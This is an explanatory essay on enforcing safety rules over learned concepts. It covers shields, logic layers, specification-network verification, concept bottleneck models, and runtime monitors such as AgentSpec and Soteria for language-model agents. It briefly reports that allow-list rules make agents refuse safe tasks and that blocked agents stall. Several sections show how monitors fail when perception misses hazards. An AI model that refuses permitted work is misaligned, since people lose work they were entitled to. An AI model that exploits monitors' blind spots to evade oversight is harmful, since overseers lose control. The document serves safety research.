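# Writing enforceable safety rules over concepts that a neural network learned itself

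## What a safety rule needs from its variables

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit logical formulas. One of its main uses is safety. Engineers write a rule that a system must not break, and a program enforces it. The rule is about things people can name, such as pedestrians and traffic lights for a car, or whether a message makes a threat for a system that writes text. A neural network receives pixels or words as long lists of numbers, so something has to turn those numbers into "there is a pedestrian" or "there is no pedestrian" before a rule can apply.

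A *concept* is a property that a person can name and to which a system assigns a value. A *rule* is a logical formula over concepts and actions, and its *variables* are the concepts it contains. The *extractor* is whatever supplies their values. Engineers can build an extractor separately from the model they want to constrain and choose the concepts themselves. They can also train the concepts into the model, or search a trained model for concepts it learned on its own. A rule that relies on concepts inside the network could use anything the network has learned to recognise, but it is difficult to know when such a concept is good enough to use in a rule.

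### The traffic rule

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving task in which a network sees a dashcam image and the car must either stop or go. The rule is "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", or in symbols:

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇒ stop

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". Their own formula runs in both directions, so it also forbids stopping when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, which safety does not require.

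Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road while the light is green, and the extractor outputs "false" for both variables. The left side of the formula is then false, which makes the implication true whatever is on the right side, so "go" satisfies the rule. A logic engine that checks the formula will correctly approve the action, and the car will hit the pedestrian.

If the network instead detects a pedestrian on an empty road, the car only makes a needless stop. Which error is more dangerous depends on the rule. When a concept permits an action, as a green light permits the car to go, the dangerous error is detecting the concept when it is absent.

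### Three ways to enforce it

A *shield* is a component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks or replaces those that break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. With the traffic rule, the first kind of shield would remove "go" from the list whenever either variable is true. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a formal specification and a simplified model of how the environment behaves. This lets the shield act early, which matters when, for example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge.

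A shield needs a correct model of the environment and a correct reading of the current state. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) define a "perfect-perception shield" as a map from each *true* state to the set of actions allowed there. If the map is given a camera's reading of the state instead, and that reading is wrong, it returns the actions allowed in some other state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, acknowledges that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

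One variant works with uncertain readings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a logic program takes probabilities for the basic facts, which a neural network may supply, and computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then reweights the system's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) restates the formula:

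π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π(a | s) is the original probability of choosing action a in state s, π⁺ is the probability after shielding, and the denominator is the probability that the original policy acts safely. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Going is then safe with probability 0.08, and stopping with probability 1. A policy that would have gone with probability 0.7 now goes with probability 0.056 / 0.356, or about 0.16. If the extractor had assigned 0.01 to each variable, the probability of going would have stayed at about 0.70, even if a pedestrian was on the road.

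The rule can also be built into the model as a *logic layer*, a final layer that prevents the network from outputting any combination of values that breaks the rule. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) presents one that engineers can attach to any network. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works using its own driving rule. The network assigns a probability to every combination of concepts and action. The layer then sets the probabilities of the forbidden combinations to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

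The arithmetic can have an unwelcome effect. Take a network that puts the chance of a pedestrian at 0.6 but favours "go" at 0.9, treat the two as independent, and leave the red light out:

| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, go | 0.54 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, stop | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| No pedestrian, go | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pedestrian, stop | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The most probable output is now "no pedestrian, go". It satisfies the rule perfectly, because the pedestrian has disappeared from the output.

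Designers can prevent this by fixing the concepts before the action. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that sets the variables in an order the user specifies and restricts each one to values compatible with those already set. If "pedestrian" and "red light" come first, the layer restricts the action to fit them, but if the action comes first, choosing "go" forces both concepts to "false". The layer guarantees a consistent output in either order, so choosing the order is a safety decision.

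A weaker method adds the rule to training as a penalty and drops it afterwards, so the network can still break the rule on a new image. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) objects that in autonomous driving even a 0.001% probability of breaking a constraint can be considered harmful.

Every logic layer needs a formula and variables that are already defined. Bortolotti and colleagues test whether language models can write the formula from a plain description. They supply each variable's name and meaning, because they treat choosing the symbols as a separate problem. A formula that is too strict rules out some correct outputs, and one that is too loose allows some wrong ones, regardless of whether the variable "pedestrian" tracks pedestrians.

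Engineers can also try to prove, before deployment, that a network obeys the rule on every possible input. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider the requirement that a car decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. Writing this as a formula over pixels would mean describing every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. If anyone could do that, they remark, nobody would need machine learning to detect stop signs. They train a second network instead, the *specification network*, and put it into the formula:

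if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Here x is the image, f is the driving network and g is the network that recognises stop signs. A program translates both networks into arithmetic constraints and searches for an input that breaks the implication. Engineers can study any such input as a concrete failure. If none exists, the property holds for all inputs.

The proof covers only images in which the reference network g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign behind a branch, the rule's condition is false for that image, and the proof still holds whatever the driving network f does. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could provide reference networks. Someone would still have to establish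 that these networks recognise stop signs.

### Concept bottleneck models

The extractor can also be part of the network that the rule constrains. The standard design for this is the *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts its output from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its present form. They used it to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

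For the traffic task, the first part of such a network, g, would take an image x and output one number for each concept, ĉ = g(x). The second part, the *label predictor* f, would receive only those numbers and output "stop" or "go", ŷ = f(ĉ). To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, engineers resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, then train the network on images that people have labeled with the correct concept values and the correct output.

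Training uses two measures of error. The *concept loss* compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the *task loss* compares the predicted output with the correct one. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept values. The label predictor meets g's predictions, mistakes included, only once the model is in use.
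- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so that the label predictor can adapt to the errors g typically makes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

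The weight λ can be small in practice. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

The choice of training regime matters for a safety rule because it affects what the concept values contain. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) warn that joint training can produce *leakage*, which is information in a concept's value beyond what the concept's true value carries. Sequential training can reduce leakage, but independent training is usually better for avoiding it. With independent training, however, both halves may need concept labels, which are expensive to collect.

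Neuro-symbolic predictors like those Marconato and colleagues study keep the first half of this design but replace the learned label predictor with fixed logic. They usually learn from correct outputs alone, without concept labels. Under the traffic rule, a network can then confuse pedestrians with red lights and still give the correct output, since either one leads to "stop".

A bottleneck also permits *intervention*, in which a person overwrites a concept's predicted value and the output updates. Koh and colleagues stress that the change happens inside the model, not in the world. A doctor can correct "swelling" in the model and get a more accurate arthritis grade even though swelling does not cause arthritis. Intervention on a single concept works as intended only if the label predictor has no source of information other than the named concepts. If the image also reaches the label predictor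 by a *bypass*, a path that skips those concepts, setting "pedestrian" to "true" may not change the decision.

### Soft and hard concepts

A *hard* concept is true or false, while a *soft* concept takes a value on a scale, usually a probability between 0 and 1. Rules in ordinary logic need hard values, but networks produce soft ones. In Koh and colleagues' classification models, the label predictor under sequential or joint training receives raw scores rather than the probabilities that a standard function computes from them.

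Someone has to choose a threshold to convert the detector's scores into true or false values. In the example of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, a threshold of 0.5 gives "red light true, pedestrian false", and the car stops for the light. Without the red light, the car would not stop for a pedestrian scored at 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would make it stop, but would probably also make it stop for many objects that aren't pedestrians, such as lamp posts. The logic doesn't determine the right threshold, which depends on the detector's errors and the consequences of each kind of error.

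Rounding also discards distinctions that matter for safety. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near zero can mean weak evidence that a concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or no information either way. A hard variable turns all three into "no pedestrian". When low sun blinds the camera, a careful engineer would want the car to treat "unknown" differently from "absent".

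Keeping the soft value preserves the uncertainty, but a number with many decimals can also carry information unrelated to pedestrians. Knab and colleagues report that continuous values dominate the literature and are more prone to this leakage than discrete ones.

### Grounded in the world, or used by the model

People can mean two things when they call a concept "faithful". A variable is *grounded* when it is true if and only if the condition it names holds in the world. A concept is *used by the model* when the model's decision depends on it in the way the rule assumes.

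A shield on actions needs only grounded variables. For example, a shield that blocks "go" when a pedestrian is in the road gives the same protection whether the driving network would have stopped because of the pedestrian, because of the brake lights ahead, or not at all.

Some rules concern how a model reaches its output. A manufacturer might require that a car stop because it has detected a pedestrian, not merely because the car in front is braking, since there won't always be a car in front. For this rule to work, the concept must be grounded, or the rule would govern something other than pedestrians, and the model's decision must depend on that concept. An extractor built outside the model gives no evidence about the model's own reasoning, however accurate it is.

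A concept can be grounded even if the network doesn't use it to produce its output. Koh and colleagues describe multitask models, in which one branch of a network predicts the concepts and another predicts the output. The concept branch may detect every pedestrian, yet overwriting its prediction cannot change the car's decision, because the output branch doesn't take that prediction as input. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) provides a clear example of a similar gap in how one language model represents its conversation partner's expertise. The attribute was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change did affect the output when made past the network's midpoint. The experiment covered only one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

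The reverse case is a "pedestrian" variable that responds to zebra crossings. The car stops whenever the variable is true, and overwriting the variable changes what the car does, so the model does use it. But the variable fails when someone crosses elsewhere. Knab and colleagues give a milder example, a network that learns to recognise "outdoors" by the presence of grass.

The two properties need different evidence. Researchers often look for a concept inside a network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the concept from the network's internal activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, at least on data like the test data. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) distinguishes whether information is present from whether the network uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that only intervention can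 settle whether a concept drives behaviour.

### Five tests for a learned concept

These requirements translate into five tests that engineers can put to any concept before they write a rule over it.

| Test | Question | What failure would look like in the traffic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Is the variable true when, and only when, the named thing is present? | "Pedestrian" responds to zebra crossings |
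| Completeness | Do the concepts cover everything that the task or the rule depends on? | No variable covers a person on a scooter |
| Leakage | Does the value carry information beyond the concept's true value? | The decimals of "pedestrian" also encode the speed of the car ahead |
| Response to intervention | Does overwriting the value change the output as the rule assumes? | Setting "pedestrian" to "true" leaves the car moving |
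| Known error rate | How often is the reading wrong, and under what conditions? | Nobody has measured missed pedestrians at night |

Knab and colleagues call a concept set complete if it captures everything needed to predict the output, but a safety rule may need fewer concepts. Driving well may take hundreds of concepts and the traffic rule mentions only two, so a set that is far too small for driving can still be sufficient for the rule, provided that "pedestrian" covers everyone the rule is meant to protect.

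The error rate must also be specific. An overall accuracy figure combines missed pedestrians with false alarms, but only missed pedestrians make the traffic rule fail. Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate the probability of each possible reading for each true state. The measured probabilities may no longer hold after deployment if the light, weather or camera differs from when engineers collected the data.

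## The case for rules over hand-specified symbols

The most direct way to get variables that pass these tests is to choose them first and build a separate extractor that outputs only those variables. Two of the five tests then matter much less. Leakage is a danger when a trained label predictor can learn to use the extra information, but a fixed formula isn't trained. Response to intervention doesn't matter for a shield on actions, which needs only grounded variables. The other three tests cover meaning, completeness and the error rate, and engineers can run them on the extractor alone, against labeled data, before they train the network that will act.

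The separation also makes the guarantee independent of how the network works, so a manufacturer can retrain its driving network every week and keep the same shield.

### How a program builds a shield from a rule

Alshiekh and colleagues explain shield synthesis with the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve and learns by trial and error which water levels save energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

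They write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) ⇒ (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) ⇒ (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more. The whole formula is a *safety specification*, meaning that any violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterward can undo it. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because a car that has not arrived yet may still arrive.

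A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks facts such as "the valve opened one second ago". Engineers supply a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes how the water level can change. The program combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment player picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller player picks an action. The controller player loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

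The program solves the game by working backward. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this until no new states are marked. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, and the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in that region.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield never lets the valve open above level 93. If the valve opened at 94, two litres a second could flow in for three seconds while nothing flowed out, and the level would reach the forbidden 100. The rule doesn't mention 93; the program derived it from the rule and the abstraction in less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

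The guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves as the abstraction describes. If a pipe bursts and the level drops faster than the abstraction allows, the algorithm counts the game as a win for the controller, regardless of what happens next.

The shield also needs the water level as an input. In another experiment, a network plays the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The network's only input is the screen, but the shield gets the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state. The shielded player broke neither of its two rules, but a car on a real road has no simulator to supply such values.

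Both demands still limit the method. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding is little used in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory. Their software connects shields to standard training tools, but the user normally has to supply a model of the environment and a translation function that maps each observation to the model's variables. Their own grid worlds need no translation function because the software generates the model from the simulated environment. The current version also works only for small state spaces.

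### Reading the symbols from pixels

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify the missing translation as one of three assumptions that fail in real autonomous systems. Verification tools take the positions of obstacles as given, while a real vehicle has to infer them from cameras and other sensors. (The other two assumptions are that designers know how every agent makes its decisions, and how each action affects quantities such as position and speed.)

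Their system, FOSSIL, fills the gap with template matching. In the Atari game Road Runner, it searches the screen for stored pictures of the objects that matter for safety, such as the car and the coyote, and passes their positions to a safety monitor. The player also has to collect bird seed, but the monitor needs no template for it, because missing the seed isn't dangerous. The network that plays the game still receives the whole screen and can learn about the seed by itself.

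This division of labour makes hand-specified symbols more practical, because a shield needs symbols only for the hazards, whereas game-playing agents that base their whole policy on extracted objects need a symbol for everything that affects the score. However, Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL does nothing to ensure that the template matching is robust.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2020) replaced the templates with a trained detector. The only labeled data its method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), requires is one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program creates training images by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions, with rotations and flips, so the correct position of every object is known. A small network learns to estimate, for each point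 in the image, the probability that an object of a given type has its centre there. If the probability is at least 0.5 and higher than at the neighbouring points, the detector adds the object's type and position to a list.

The second component is a monitor that takes this list and a proposed action and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. Hunt and colleagues derive it from a proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous physical motion. The statement to prove has the form

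init ⇒ [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

*init* describes the permitted starting states, *ctrl* the choices open to the controller, and *plant* the differential equations of motion. The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "in every state this can lead to". The whole formula means that a system starting in any permitted state stays safe, however many times the controller chooses and the system then moves according to the equations. Researchers prove this once, before training, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

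During training, the detector and the monitor check every action the network proposes. If an action fails, the system replaces it with one drawn at random from the safe actions. If the system always replaced an unsafe action with the same safe one, proposing either would have the same result, and training would give the network no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe one.

### A braking example

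Hunt and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a point that moves along a line toward a fixed obstacle. Let d be the gap to the obstacle, v the speed, B the strongest braking, T the longest time between two decisions, and ε a margin for errors in perception. The monitor allows acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

The formula limits the point's stopping distance. In time T the point travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches speed v + aT. It then travels a further (v + aT)²/2B under full braking. The sum of the two distances must be smaller than d − ε, and multiplying both sides by 2B gives the condition above.

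Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes a decision every half second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 5.25 metres before the next decision and then needs 12.1 metres to stop. With a safety margin of 1 metre, the monitor therefore requires a gap of more than 18.35 metres. The gap must be more than 16 metres for the car to hold its speed, and more than 11 metres for it to brake immediately. If the detector reports a gap of 17 metres, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate.

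The proof covers every controller that respects the condition, including a neural network that nobody understands. But it depends on the number 17. The example bounds the error in the perceived positions of the car and the obstacle by ε/2 each, so the gap is wrong by at most ε, which the margin covers. If the true gap is instead 13 metres, the monitor still lets the car hold its speed. Half a second later the obstacle is 8 metres away, the car needs 10 metres to stop, and it crashes even if the detector has corrected itself by then. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, there is no gap to put into the formula, and the monitor allows any acceleration.

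### What VSRL assumes and what it achieved

VSRL's guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and designers know an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. The system starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions at least one safe action is still available.
3. The model of the environment's motion covers everything that can actually happen.
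4. The abstract model of the controller covers everything the agent can actually do.

Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That seems fair for the fourth, since designers know which actions they gave the agent. The first is much stronger than it looks, because it must hold for every object in every image. A single missed pedestrian violates it, and no finite set of test images can prove that it holds.

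The main safety theorem states that, under these assumptions, safe(ψ(s)) holds for every state s the system visits. Since s is the image and ψ is the detector, the theorem is about the positions the detector reports. Only the first assumption connects those positions to objects in the world. Shields designed for imperfect perception, such as Scarbro and Mangal's, replace the fixed bound with measured error probabilities.

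Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, the standard learning algorithm they built it on, in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. In the second, a cruise-control task, a car has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the third, the agent has to reach a goal without touching any obstacle. In the fourth, the agent earns rewards for cleaning up messes, but hitting an obstacle creates new ones, which gives it an incentive to hit obstacles. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

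| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

Enforcing the safety rules barely reduced reward, and in cruise control it increased it. The zero violation counts are strong evidence that the monitor works when the detector does, but they provide little evidence about detection on a road. The objects in these environments have a constant size and appearance, which is why one picture of each was enough, while pedestrians vary in size and may be half hidden behind a van.

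### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues use specification networks to supply a rule's symbols, which extends the approach to objects like stop signs, whose appearance varies too much for a template. They tested this on 2,200 verification tasks with handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required the network under test to assign an image to a certain sign's class whenever the specification network recognised that sign. The verification program proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. On the digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

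The traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues believe this low resolution explains the success. The specification networks for these signs had just 15 hidden neurons. A detector that small may miss many signs, and the proof doesn't cover missed signs, so any report of the proof needs to include the specification network's miss rate.

Another problem is that a search for counterexamples over all possible images often finds one that looks like noise and that no camera would record. Xie and colleagues suggest adding another specification network, an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress and reconstruct typical images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the rule can exclude any image with a large reconstruction error. The proof then applies only to inputs that the autoencoder treats as normal, which makes "normal" another learned symbol.

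### Tool calls as ready-made symbols

Perception is much less of a problem for many language-model agents because they act by calling tools, such as a payment service or a booking system. Each call has a name and arguments, for example *transfer(recipient, amount)*, which a program can read exactly, so rules can use them as symbols.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules over such calls. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One example triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. On a benchmark of household robot tasks, the agent without rules carried out 78.57% of the instructions that would break or drop something. With rules, it carried out none of these and none in the other nine hazard categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.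 But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the rules fitted the test's hazards unusually well.

Rules like these check one action at a time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents (2026)* rates AgentSpec and similar monitors as the best combination of practicality and proven benefit, but notes that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. Blocking an action can also leave an agent stuck. *The Verifier Tax (2026)* reports that safety checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but that agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before running out of turns.

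*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) addresses both problems by checking a whole plan before the agent acts. Its rules are formulas over the *trace*, the record of every tool call with its arguments and result. For example, an airline's policy may be that nobody can cancel a reservation after flying part of it. The formula for this policy requires every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true" for "no flights flown". A language model writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys all the formulas. If the proof fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times. A monitor then checks each actual call and blocks any that would break a formula. When a call is blocked, the agent uses the plan to find another way forward.

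He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work such as file management. Soteria broke no rules. The rival methods avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks, and one of them, AgentSpec, ranged from 46.5% to 93% depending on the model and the type of task. Soteria's result is partly guaranteed by the test's design, because the evaluation counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces.

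With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, against 46.5%. It completed only 18.6% of the computer tasks. The same model without any guardrail finished 30.2% of those, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Each airline task also cost more than twice as much with Soteria as with the other methods, because Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation.

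*Reason Less, Verify More (2026)* found a similar benefit with a much simpler method, which ran short Python checks on tool arguments and database records. Blocking a forbidden action could raise the success rate, because the action would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

These formulas still took human work. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of the three benchmarks, producing 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers checked them clause by clause against the policy. They still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing the results. Soteria also relies on accurate descriptions of its tools, much as VSRL relies on an accurate detector. If the airline's database wrongly returns "no flights flown", the agent can cancel the reservation without violating any formula.

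### Hazards that have no symbol

The main objection to hand-specified symbols is that many hazards have no template, detector or interface field. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to anyone in a day, it must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the first two exactly by keeping a running total and recording the revocation. The third depends on whether the text "contains personal information", and the email tool has no field for that, so someone has to judge the text and will sometimes be wrong. Ray proves exactly which policies a monitor can enforce, but assumes that the truth values of such predicates are given.

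AgentSpec has the same limit. Wang and colleagues mention *contains_sensitive_info* as a possible condition, but naming it doesn't provide a way to compute it. Their driving rules use events such as *pedestrian_detected*, which come from the driving software's own perception, so the rules miss whatever the software fails to detect.

One reply is to write rules about what is permitted. Wang and colleagues' robot may pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. If the list omits something harmless, the robot refuses a safe task, but it doesn't pour water onto a laptop that nobody thought to mention. A list of forbidden things, however, allows any harmful action it omits. For example, a check for only the delete command "rm" will miss a program that deletes the same files by other means. The email assistant could likewise ask for approval before writing to anyone outside an approved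 list, whatever the message contains. This would enforce Ray's third rule without having to judge the text, but it would cause many needless interruptions.

The approach works less well when the harm can occur in any permitted action. A rule against threats can't rely on the recipient's address, because people also threaten those they know, and a list of approved sentences would make a writing assistant useless. Engineers can still build a separate detector, as Hunt and colleagues did for obstacles, but they can't create its training data by pasting one picture of a threat onto many backgrounds. The detector would have to learn what a threat is from many labeled messages, including veiled and sarcastic threats, and the language model it is supposed to constrain may already recognize threats better.

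## The case for rules over concepts trained into the network

Once people have labeled messages as threats or harmless, engineers can use the labels to train the model itself instead of a separate detector. They build the model as a concept bottleneck, which has to predict concepts such as "making a threat" before it produces an output. They still choose each concept's name and definition before training and can still test each concept against labels on new data. Because the model bases its output on the concepts, engineers can also write rules about how it reaches that output.

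The step from concepts to output can also be simple enough to check completely. A label predictor that receives ten true-or-false concepts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and a program can try them all. The 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, which is too many to try, so the label predictor needs a form that a program can analyze without testing every combination.

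### A memory of rules

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, give it the form of a stored list of logical rules. Their model, Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns the rules from data and then produces an output in three steps:

1. A neural network reads the input and predicts the concepts, which the researchers round to true or false at a threshold of 50%.
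2. A second network, the selector, picks a rule from the list, usually by looking at the input itself.
3. A program evaluates the rule on the predicted concepts. The output is "true" if they meet all of the rule's conditions.

Every concept has one of three roles in a rule: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. For example, in a test with red and green digits, CMR learned that a digit is even if it is a 2, and that its colour is irrelevant.

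During training, each rule is a list of numbers, which a small network decodes into probabilities for the three roles. After training, CMR keeps the most likely role for each concept, which leaves a fixed list that people can read and correct. In one experiment, Debot and colleagues gave CMR too few rules for adding two digits, and it used a single rule for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After they added a rule for 1 + 2 by hand and resumed training, the learned rule covered only 3 + 0.

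The selector lets CMR perform well even when important concepts are missing, because it can use the rest of the image. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network that gives yes-or-no answers, whatever the concepts are. Their proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. This reveals a weakness, because the selector can produce any output by picking a suitable rule, regardless of the concepts. To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the concepts of the positive examples they are applied to.

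The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which each model got all outputs right.

| Task | Bottleneck with a neural label predictor | CMR | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 97.41 | 97.25 | 83.26 |
| The same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 72.51 | 94.65 | 83.26 |
| Hair and sex of celebrities in photographs | 50.29 | 63.17 | 65.33 |
| Positive or negative restaurant reviews | 83.70 | 85.14 | 88.67 |

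CMR therefore gives up a few points at most against an unrestricted network, and on the digits it does better.

### A proof for every choice of rule

Nobody knows before deployment which rule the selector will pick for a given image, so the proof has to cover every choice. A program first writes the list of rules as one formula in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It adds a variable for each rule, which is true when the selector picks that rule, and requires exactly one of them to be true. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula always holds, then searches for values that satisfy the rules but break the constraint.

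Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, suggest a constraint for a bird classifier: whenever it predicts "black wings", it must predict neither "white wings" nor "pigeon". Suppose CMR has learned two rules for pigeons:

- Rule 1: pigeon if grey body and not black wings
- Rule 2: pigeon if white wings and not black wings

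With s₁ and s₂ for the selector's choice, the formula is

(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ (pigeon ⇔ (s₁ ∧ grey body ∧ ¬black wings) ∨ (s₂ ∧ white wings ∧ ¬black wings))

where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both" and ¬ means "not". Now set "black wings" to true. If the selector picks rule 1, its condition "not black wings" fails and "pigeon" is false. If it picks rule 2, the same condition fails. So "black wings" rules out "pigeon" whichever rule the selector picks and whatever the other concepts are. CMR's actual output is an average of the rules' results, weighted by the selector's probabilities, but an average of zeros is still zero.

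If rule 2 required only white wings, the checker would find a counterexample in which a bird is predicted to have both "black wings" and "white wings" and the selector picks rule 2. Engineers could see at once which rule to repair.

The selector can bypass the concepts because it can read the whole image, but this proof holds regardless of what it reads. However, a single loose rule can make a proof impossible. For example, one of the rules that CMR learned for restaurant reviews predicts "positive" with no conditions. The selector can always pick that rule, so nobody could prove that any combination of concepts rules out a positive review.

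How engineers define the output matters. To prove that a car never goes when it predicts a pedestrian, they can make "go" the output and check that every rule for "go" requires "no pedestrian". If they make "stop" the output instead, CMR might learn two natural rules, "stop if pedestrian" and "stop if red light". The proof would then fail, because when a pedestrian crosses on a green light, the selector could pick the red-light rule, whose condition is false, and the car would go.

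### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the step from concepts to output and takes the concepts as given. It gives no protection if the network fails to detect a bird's black wings or, for the traffic rule, a pedestrian.

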